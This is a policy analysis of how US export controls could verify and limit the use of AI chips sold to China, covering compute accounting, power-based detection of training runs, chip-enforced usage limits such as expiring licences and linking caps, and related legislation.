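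### Ruling out a large run

Auditors can check for a forbidden run without identifying everything that a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which the owner keeps a record of what its chips do and lets a verifier confirm part of it. The owner then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

In the example, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers takes about 70 million of the 87.6 million chip-hours. Auditors can rule out such a run once they have confirmed that more than 17.5 million hours, or 20%, went to something else. To also rule out 8-bit training, which would need only 35 million hours, they must account for 60% of the total.

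Inspectors can check an entry in the register by rerunning the declared work and comparing the results. A few random checks would expose a large lie. If the developer declared its 10<sup>26</sup> run as serving customers, 80% of its chip-hours would be falsely labeled, and two checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 10% of the hours were falsely labeled, inspectors would need 29 checks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that a rerun always reveals a false label. Rerunning the work also requires the model and its inputs, which the developer will not want to hand over.

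### Telling training from other work

Training produces a repeating pattern in a chip's activity and power draw that inference lacks. Each training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that calculates corrections to the weights, and an update that applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. During the update, the chip briefly draws less power because memory speed limits its work. Inference consists only of forward passes.

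Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's ordinary health readings are enough to detect training. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including the H200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then disguised training and improved the classifier to catch it. The classifier caught 43% to 87% of training hidden by the hardest disguises when it had not seen that disguise before.

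An inspector's own sensor avoids the problem of forged readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 open AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, and detected three at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%, but the rule may do less well against a new disguise. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

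Both methods learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead records only the work that the owner has declared and flags anything that looks different. The test used one H200 and a small model with 168 million parameters. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and served a model for only 28 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

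The method's accuracy depends on the recording of permitted work. The monitor flagged declared work as suspicious if the recording had left out that type of work. It could also miss hidden training when the recording included some training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. They would also need several sessions, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A cloud company that runs hundreds of customers' programs would have far more to record than the three activities in the test.

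Inspectors may have access only to a whole building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on that supply. In the simulation, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them.

| Study | Signal | Test | False alarms | Ordinary training detected | Most difficult disguise detected |
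|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips at once | 3.06% | 98.9% | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | One H200, 17 models | Not given separately | 94–100% | 48–88%, or 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe | One H200, one small model | 0.6% while generating text | 100% | 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter | Simulation | 1% | 96% | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

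*The studies define their rates differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 87% comes with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.*

These are good results for research that is mostly less than six months old, but none of them comes from a working cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judges 30 seconds of activity at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip that only served customers would produce about 88 false flags a day, and 20,000 such chips would produce 1.8 million. Inspectors would have to ignore single flags and look for thousands of chips that seem to be training together for weeks. Frontier runs fit that pattern, so large runs should be much easier to detect than short ones. Combining flags would not prevent false alarms from a legitimate program that always resembles training.

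Evading detection can also require much more compute. In the building-level simulation, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. In small-scale training, such variation increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A developer short of chips would therefore lose much of the benefit of buying more.

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference by physical measurements would miss some of the computation used for training. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts at a problem are physically doing inference, but their output is used for training. An auditor would have to trace that output to find out what the computation was for.

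### How much work a power meter can miss

Power consumption might seem a simple way to check the total, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The same electricity bill can pay for a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on how much work an owner could hide this way:

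hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Calculations based on measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, show that a verifier with only a power meter might not be able to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the owner may do the hidden work in a faster number format. The 116% is a worst case, but one known schedule hides at least 41%. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the worst case would fall to 5.9%.

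At full speed, the 20,000 H200s in the example could perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six months. If they behaved like A100s, 41% of that, or 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, could be hidden, which is enough for a second run as large as the declared one. With repeat runs, the amount that could be hidden would fall to about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. A power meter is therefore much better at showing that training is happening than at measuring how much.

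*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries another approach for cases where nobody can trust the chip's readings. It measures how running other work changes the timing and memory use of four kinds of task that an outsider could give the chip. The approach needs no on-site probe, but the owner still controls the machine that performs the tasks.

### Audits inside a rival state

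Most of these methods need the cooperation of the country under inspection. Someone has to install and guard a current probe, and recording permitted work requires access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying an international agreement on AI is probably feasible, but only with a lot of political will and some participation by the monitored countries. An export licence is a weaker basis for cooperation than a treaty, because Beijing has not agreed to it and gets only chips it already hesitates to import in return.

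Developers' need to protect their secrets is a further obstacle. Power and temperature readings reveal no weights or training data, which makes them the easiest evidence to share. Avellar and Grunewald call even usage records "relatively invasive", and competitors could indeed infer from a sudden rise in a company's chip-hours that a new model is coming. Repeating a training run exposes almost everything. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a claim about the run is true without revealing anything else, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient at this scale. He proposed that inspectors repeat the work on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, without taking a copy away, but Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

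The buyer also has to trust the security processor that measures the chip's computation. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing hidden controls, and a processor that monitors everything the chip does is unlikely to reassure them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could design the processor together, or that each could supply its own and the chip would work only when the two agreed. They also propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, testing one device in every 1,000 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. These measures might suit a treaty between governments, but they are far too slow for the sale of a chip that is already two generations old.

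Accounting also covers only declared chips. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the third quarter amount to at most about 3% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies own or rent. A buyer could use its H200s for work that the licence allows and do the forbidden work on chips outside the system. If BIS permitted H200s only for inference, for example, a company could use them to serve its customers and train on the older Nvidia chips that had been doing that job. The company would have kept accurate records and complied with its licence, but it would still have a better model. Restricting how the H200s are used reduces the buyer's gain only if it has few other chips that can do the forbidden work.

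### Gains below the threshold

Much of what a developer gains from extra chips would come from computation that never reaches a reporting threshold. Experiments that each use 1% as much compute as a frontier training run fall below it, and inference does not count as training. By IAPS's figures, 5,000 H200s could serve 40 million users. Even at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform only 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six months.

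Ansari lists four other ways to get around a training threshold, drawn from research by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, transfer abilities from a larger one (for instance by distillation), enlarge a model after a first training run below the threshold, or use more computation when the model answers rather than during training. All four are ordinary engineering methods, so many developers would benefit from them without trying to avoid the rule.

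A fixed reporting threshold also becomes less effective over time. If training keeps becoming about 2.4 times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and will no longer be reported. Lowering the threshold would cover it again, but would also cover many less capable models.

The reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is too low to tell BIS much about the largest licensed buyers. A company with the full allowance of 75,000 H200s could reach it in 39 days, so every such company that did serious training would have to report. BIS would learn more from the figures in the reports than from the list of companies that crossed the threshold.

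### What BIS could do with the records

A report of what chips computed does not stop anyone from training a model. To limit capability transfer, a licence would need a rule about what the buyer may do, a threshold that auditors can measure, and a response that BIS is willing to carry out. Unless the chip enforces the rule automatically, BIS would normally respond by refusing the next order.

Reports every six months could easily come too late. A buyer with 75,000 chips could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run and release the model before BIS heard of it. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud companies send an earlier alert, when a customer reaches a set fraction of the threshold. If the fraction were half, the developer with 20,000 chips would trigger the alert after 73 days and reach the threshold 73 days later. BIS could use that time to ask questions or hold back a shipment,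 though it could not recall chips already delivered.

Smaller deliveries would strengthen the threat. A company that receives all 75,000 chips at once has little reason to keep sending reports. If BIS released 15,000 every three months, and only after an acceptable report, the company would risk losing most of its order by hiding a run. Staggering deliveries costs the seller little and requires no new technology, but it works only while the buyer wants more chips.

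Even incomplete records would improve on what BIS knows now. Reports from a few large buyers would narrow estimates of how Chinese companies divide their chips between training, experiments and customers. They could also show that a company's H200s sat idle, which would suggest hoarding, or that one approved buyer was renting its chips to another to evade the per-customer limit. Avellar and Grunewald expect inspection reports to inform licence renewals, and usage records could do the same. BIS could approve more chips for a company whose records show mostly consumer services, and fewer for one that uses all its spare computing time to develop a larger model.

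The buyer would also know this, and would have good reason to make its records look harmless. BIS should therefore trust a report more when someone else's records confirm it. That favours using compute accounting first for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which offer several advantages that H200s in a Chinese company's own data centre do not. The cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore is a separate business with its own billing records, auditors can visit it without Beijing's consent, and it can cut off a customer in the middle of a run. BIS could also make regular audits a condition of the licences that its November rule requires for large rentals.

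## Usage limits enforced by the chip

Compute accounting would show BIS what a buyer had done with its chips, often after the new model was finished. A usage limit would instead prevent the chips from doing the restricted work. This is the most direct reply to the objection because it addresses the third premise, that verified chips leave authorised use unrestricted. A Chinese company could own a chip, keep it at its licensed address, and still be unable to use it for a large training run.

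The January rule does not require chips to enforce usage limits, but BIS has considered the idea before. According to CNAS, BIS asked in October 2023 for hardware designs that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and said it might exempt such chips from controls. Engineers have since proposed several designs, which restrict quite different things.

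### Expiring operating licences

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows. An export licence is a legal document and has no effect on the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip could renew its permission:

1. The chip generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. The owner sends the number to whoever issues the licences, such as a government agency.
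3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The owner loads the licence into the chip, which checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The chip works until the allowance runs out.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip stops unless it receives a new licence, because an owner could block a "stop" signal by unplugging the network cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable form of remote off switch. The method also works in data centres that aren't connected to the internet, since someone can carry the numbers and licences in and out on a storage device.

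Some of the technology for usage limits already exists. Ansari compares operating licences to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers. He also describes a RAND design in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a firmware update might be enough to add licences to existing accelerators, with the manufacturer's help. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, and the work might take about a year. But the update would limit H200s already in China only if their owners installed it, and they would have a strong incentive not to.

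A more secure version requires a new chip design. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential operation and checking licences independently. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add only about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion.

The problem is therefore time rather than space on the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all the leading designs. New chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work began in December 2026, the transition would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. An exporter could start selling chips with usage limits as soon as the first design was ready, perhaps in 2028, but buyers would have older, unrestricted chips for years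 afterwards.

A buyer with a valid operating licence can train whatever it likes until the issuer refuses to renew it. IAPS complained that BIS has almost no leverage once H200s are in China, but a chip that needs a new licence every month gives BIS leverage for as long as the chip is useful. BIS could even stop a 90-day training run after a month or two, but only if it knew about the run, so licences work best together with the audits and reports that compute accounting would supply.

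### Compute budgets

The issuer can measure the allowance in operations instead of days. In Petrie's design, the allowance falls by one with each operation the chip performs. CNAS describes a similar scheme in which the chip slows down or turns off once its work has used up the licence.

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, one H200 performs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A quarterly budget of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would therefore cut its output by two-thirds. That sounds strict, but the buyer's total also depends on how many chips it has:

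total compute = number of chips × budget per chip

A per-chip limit caps a buyer's total compute only if the number of chips sold is also capped. With 100,000 chips, the budgets add up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a quarter, nearly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Over a year, the buyer would have 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> used to train Grok 4. If China bought the 890,000 H200s that the January rule might allow, the total would be 8.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every quarter.

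Once there is a volume cap, it is unclear what the budget adds. About 32,500 unrestricted H200s would also perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a quarter, and BIS could allow that many to be sold today without waiting for new hardware. The 100,000 limited chips are in one respect worse for the seller, because the buyer could run them all at once and finish the same work in 29 days.

The main advantage of a budget is that BIS could change it after the sale. As training becomes more efficient, BIS could reduce the budget to compensate, but it could not take back chips it had already allowed to be sold. Buyers would see this flexibility as a risk.

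A budget also treats all operations alike, although it would affect some customers much more than others. To produce one word or word fragment, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per fragment. If we ignore the computation needed to read users' prompts, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be enough to produce 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> fragments, or about 7,000 a day for each of the 800 million users IAPS thinks 100,000 H200s could serve. This would be enough for an ordinary chatbot, but not for a company running agents that generate 100 times as much text.

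To limit 100,000 chips to a total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a quarter, BIS would have to set each chip's budget at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. An H200 would use that up in three days and then sit idle for the remaining 87 days of the quarter.

Ansari reports that a licence could also set maximum values for the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips, but these limits would be vulnerable to an owner who interferes with the counters' readings.

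### Limits on how many chips can be linked

An exporter could also limit how fast chips exchange results without slowing the chips themselves. It would assign every chip to a fixed group, or pod. Chips would communicate at full speed within the pod and much more slowly with everything outside it. Ansari traces one version, with an outside limit of 1 gigabyte per second, to a BIS request for comment. CNAS suggests the exporter should be able to adjust the limit after the sale, because training methods change.

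A pod of 1,000 H200s could repeat the training run for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that was competitive in late 2025, in about four months. A pod of 256 would need 16 months, and a pod of eight would need 42 years. A pod therefore has to have well under 1,000 chips to keep a buyer from training such a model.

A limit on linking chips would hardly affect inference. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. They also need very little outside bandwidth to answer users, since even 4,800 tokens a second, at four bytes each, come to about 20 kilobytes a second. The limit would therefore hinder the largest training runs but still let the buyer serve customers, run small experiments, and generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

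The limit also works only if training needs fast links, and recent results have weakened this assumption. Groups of chips can train separately and combine their results only occasionally. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained by groups of chips that exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. The start-ups that trained models over ordinary internet connections used such methods. At 16 bits per weight, their largest models, with 10 billion parameters, take up 20 gigabytes. A chip limited to 1 gigabyte per second could send the whole model in 20 seconds, which would barely slow training if updates were 38 minutes apart.

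*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets of chips in its plan for pausing dangerous AI development. But according to Ansari, it also calls the long-term value of such limits "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

BIS could respond with a much lower limit. At 0.01 gigabytes per second, sending those 20 gigabytes would take 33 minutes. A pod of eight could still answer questions, though loading a trillion-parameter model would take about three and a half hours. That limit might be acceptable for a chip sold only to run chatbots, but it would ruin the chip for most scientific computing. Ansari found no published analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate high-performance computing.

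It is also unclear whether loosely connected training can keep up with the frontier. Ten billion parameters is about 1% of the size of the largest Chinese models. In the simplest form of the method, every pod must hold a full copy of the model plus the data needed to update it during training, which takes several times as much memory as running the model. Eight H200s do not have enough memory to do this for a trillion-parameter model. A linking limit with small pods would probably still delay a frontier run and make it more expensive, but the delay may not last for the chip's whole working life.

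No chip enforces usage limits yet. Ansari rates chip-level restrictions "speculative", his lowest category, although he thinks limits on the networking equipment around the chips are closer to use. The owner of a Chinese data centre could avoid those limits by buying different networking equipment.

### Approval of individual workloads

A licence could also cover a particular job. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might start a large training run only if an authority had approved it. The developer would submit a description of the model and the planned computation, the authority would sign a permission for that specific run, and a security processor on each chip would refuse any work that did not match it.

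Petrie mentions a narrower version as future work, in which the licence permits computation only with specific model weights. This would suit exports for inference. The buyer could send BIS a hash of a finished model, and BIS would sign it without ever seeing the weights. A chip that accepts only fixed, approved weights cannot train a model, because training changes the weights. It would also be of little use for reinforcement learning, which a linking limit leaves open, since each new version of the model would need a new signature. The buyer could still have an approved model write training data for another model.

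Deciding which models to approve would be difficult. Chinese developers update their models often, and BIS has already struggled with the simpler job of checking whether a customer's office exists. The agency would have to judge models from their developers' descriptions or approve nearly everything.

Approving a model also does not control what people use it for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the owner wants to repair those weaknesses or exploit them. Similarly, a military officer and a student could use the same approved chatbot, and the chip would have no basis for blocking either.

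### Programmable guarantee hardware

The kinds of limits described so far are fixed when the chip is designed. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the parties choose rules later and change them. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea from a concept by David Dalrymple, one of the report's contributors. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

A FlexHEG device uses the same kind of enclosed security processor as the stronger design for compute accounting. This "guarantee processor" can block the AI chip's work as well as monitor it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

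The guarantee processor enforces a limit on training as follows:

1. Each device records how much computation went into a result, such as an updated part of a model, and attaches a signed receipt.
2. When another device uses that result, it adds its own computation to the total.
3. The receipts therefore follow the model from its random starting weights to its current state, across however many chips have worked on it.
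4. If the next operation would take the model over the limit, the processor blocks it.

This solves the main problem with a per-chip budget. A buyer with a thousand chips and one with a hundred thousand would face the same ceiling, say 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per model, and both could run finished models as much as they liked. The ceiling would not limit the number of smaller models or experiments, so a buyer's total computation would still depend on how many chips it had. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could do part of the work on ordinary chips outside the system and bring in the results disguised as training data. This problem is still open, though they expect a solution.

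The guarantee processor would block the chip unless the device was updated regularly, perhaps every three months, so an owner could not keep an old rule in force by refusing a new one. To make this less threatening, the designers suggest allowing a basic set of activities to continue after a licence or ruleset expires.

Petrie and Aarne outline a quicker route than designing a completely new accelerator. Data-centre chips exchange data through a component called a network interface controller, and another company could build a replacement that also acts as the guarantee processor. Software and firmware versions would be even quicker to develop but easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data-centre projects of this decade. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as plausible but without a working prototype.

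The table matches the limits to the uses of compute they would restrain.

| Limit | Largest training runs | Experiments | Inference | Stage in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Stops them if the issuer refuses renewal | Same | Same | Needs research |
| Compute budget per chip | Reduces them | Reduces them | Restricts heavy use, such as agents | Needs research |
| Linking limit | Hinders them | Allows small ones | Leaves it almost free | Speculative |
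| Approval of each workload | Allows only approved runs | Allows only approved ones | Allows only approved models | Speculative |
| FlexHEG limit per model | Blocks those above the limit | Allows those below it | Leaves it free | Needs research |

*Stages follow Ansari's ratings. The entry for workload approval uses his rating for training runs that several parties must sign.*

### Security when a state holds the hardware

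A usage limit has to keep working for years in a building that the chip's owner controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting signs of interference, may deter such an owner, but only if inspectors can examine the chips in person. An open adversary does not mind getting caught, so the chip has to resist interference or disable itself.

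Petrie and Aarne also argue that tamper evidence is enough to check what a chip has already done, but that enforcing a promise about future use requires hardware that shuts down before the owner can get around it. Usage limits on chips in China would therefore need such hardware, especially since the Chinese government could refuse to admit inspectors.

Current chips are not adequately protected against physical attack. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company's software, but Ansari cites RAND's finding that they do not protect the processor itself from physical attack. The CNAS report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work, mainly to close this gap. It recommends testing the mechanisms in easier settings first, with public prizes for finding weaknesses, and gives exports to China as an example of a harder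 setting.

Usage limits are harder to remove from thousands of chips than from a few, because physical attacks take time and specialised equipment for each chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to modify thousands one at a time. Petrie aimed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A buyer that removed the limits from 50 chips would gain almost nothing in frontier training, but it might have enough for weapons simulations. Usage limits should therefore be more dependable against capability transfer than against prohibited use.

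A flaw in the design is much more dangerous than a successful attack on one chip, because it could let users remove the limits from every chip of that model. Petrie would include several independently designed security circuits so that no single mistake defeats the limits. FlexHEG puts most of its protection in one enclosure, which Ansari considers easier to strengthen but also a single point of failure. A state that found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until it needed the chips, so BIS might not learn before then that its limits had failed.

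This should affect how many limited chips BIS allows companies to export. If 100,000 unrestricted H200s are too many, BIS can consider 100,000 limited ones safe only to the extent that it trusts the limits. Nobody has yet tested any of these designs against a state determined to break them.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Even a secure limit is useful only if the manufacturer agrees to build it and the buyer accepts it, and so far neither has seemed very willing.

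On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. It cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that remote-shutdown technology was mature. Less than a week later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers.

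A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, while a kill switch lets someone else turn the device off, openly or secretly. Operating licences need not involve a backdoor. CNAS emphasises that they require no secret monitoring, and Petrie and Aarne want open designs that anyone can audit. But a licence required for general use is a kill switch in practice, and Petrie and colleagues describe it as "effectively a remote off-switch".

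Reber has a point about security, because whoever holds the signing keys can stop every chip that depends on them, and a thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests keeping backups, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign. These measures would reduce the risk, but hospitals and banks that run on the same chips might reasonably prefer no such risk at all. CNAS itself warns of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with built-in government access and serious security flaws.

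Beijing worries about dependence as much as secret access, so an open design would address only part of its concern. If BIS must renew a licence every month, China knows that the United States could shut down its data centres in a dispute over Taiwan by refusing to renew. Joint control of the keys by both governments would remove this risk, but Washington would lose the power to refuse a renewal by itself, which makes the sale safer for the United States.

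Congress has avoided the issue of usage limits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would show where chips are but could not disable those that smugglers had diverted. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Eastland, said the purpose was to tag each chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". Supporters have given assurances that location software could not slow or stop a chip. These have probably made the bill easier to pass, but they would also make a later demand for usage limits look like a broken promise.

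Even the milder requirement, mandatory tracking, met resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said it could be costly, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia has since accepted compulsory tracking for some overseas customers, which shows its position can change under political pressure, but Fleet Intelligence does not switch anything off.

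### Whether a limited chip would find a buyer

A usage budget that cut the H200's output by two-thirds would eliminate its price advantage over Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Over three months, the limited H200 would do about 10% less arithmetic per dollar than the Huawei chip, and its owner would depend on American permission to use it. Nvidia could lower the price, but the buyer might then order more chips.

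Expiring licences reduce the value further. Suppose a buyer plans to use a chip for four years but thinks it has a 20% chance of losing the licence for good in each year after the first. It can then expect only about three years of use.

Chips with a linking limit are easier to sell, because a company that wants them for inference loses little. Alibaba or ByteDance might well buy them for consumer services and keep sensitive work on Huawei's chips. But Beijing has already discouraged purchases of the H20, and it would have a particular reason to keep these chips out because Huawei is strongest in inference.

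Limited chips would also let a company use more of its older, unrestricted Nvidia chips for training, just as H200s licensed only for inference would. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese companies own about 900,000 H100-equivalents of legal and smuggled foreign chips, so they could keep doing this until most of those chips were too old for frontier work. Limited chips would therefore still provide some uplift, though less than unrestricted H200s would.

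Whether a chip with usage limits could satisfy opponents of sales and still find buyers depends on which uses worry them. A chip restricted to inference might reassure someone worried about frontier training, once the buyer's unrestricted chips are outdated, and plenty of companies would want it. Someone worried about the Chinese military using existing models, or about thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws, would need inference restricted as well, and few companies would want that chip.

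### Conditional export controls

American policy could give manufacturers a reason to develop these features. Under conditional export controls, BIS would announce what a chip must be able to do to qualify for easier rules, and manufacturers would decide how to achieve it.

The detailed proposal from rebuilding.tech would amend an exception that let each company in a middle tier of countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The limit would fall to 200 for chips without a "High Security" certificate and stay at 1,700 for chips with one. To qualify, a chip would need protection against tampering and at least one of two other features. Location verification would count from 60 days after the rule's publication. A way to make the chip much less useful for forbidden work, such as revoking its operating licence or slowing its links, would count from ten months after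 publication. The manufacturer would have to prove to BIS that the features worked, and BIS could withdraw the certificate if they failed.

The proposal sensibly tightens the rules for ordinary chips and leaves them unchanged for secure ones, so if a security feature failed, the United States would be no worse off than before. The proposal also has a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer storage that qualifies.

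However, the exception was part of the Biden administration's system of country tiers. The Trump administration was already working to replace that system in May 2025, AI Frontiers reported, and later rescinded it. BIS would need to attach the idea to another rule, such as the new licence requirement for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. The ten-month deadline also looks too short for anything beyond firmware.

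The safeguard would not work for China. BIS would be using security features to justify sales there that it would otherwise refuse, so the United States would be worse off if a feature failed. CNAS nevertheless included China in a similar plan in 2024. It suggested that the Commerce Department promise manufacturers better access to export markets if they built the features, possibly by relaxing the presumption of denial for "lower-risk customers in China".

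BIS has since granted that reward in the January rule without requiring any on-chip security in return. Washington could still offer access for Blackwell or later chips, which manufacturers want more. But Nvidia may reasonably expect to win further concessions by lobbying, as it did with the H200, and lobbying costs less than redesigning a chip.

### Foster's licensing bill

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, Infobae reports. Under that bill, advanced processors would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify that licence before connecting.

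Foster has wanted such limits for some time. Reuters reported that he aims to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under American export controls, and noted that this would be more complex to build than location verification. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk given in May, Foster (2025) called for time-limited licences and for international cooperation on licensing AI chips. Cooperation would make the plan more acceptable abroad, since buyers would not depend on a single government, but it would take longer to negotiate.

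As described so far, the bill mainly targets smuggling. A chip smuggled to China would not start, which is a stronger control than the location check in the Chip Security Act. An H200 sold to Alibaba under an export licence would presumably receive its operating licence and start normally. To limit capability transfer, the law would also have to let BIS attach conditions to renewal of the operating licence, such as a compute budget or an acceptable report on recent training runs.

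The bill would come too late for the H200. If Congress passed it in 2027 and manufacturers needed one to four years to change their designs, the first chips with secure licences would appear between 2028 and 2031. The AI Overwatch Act, if it becomes law this month, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China until at least mid-2028. Congress may therefore have to decide whether to extend that block before it knows if the licences work.
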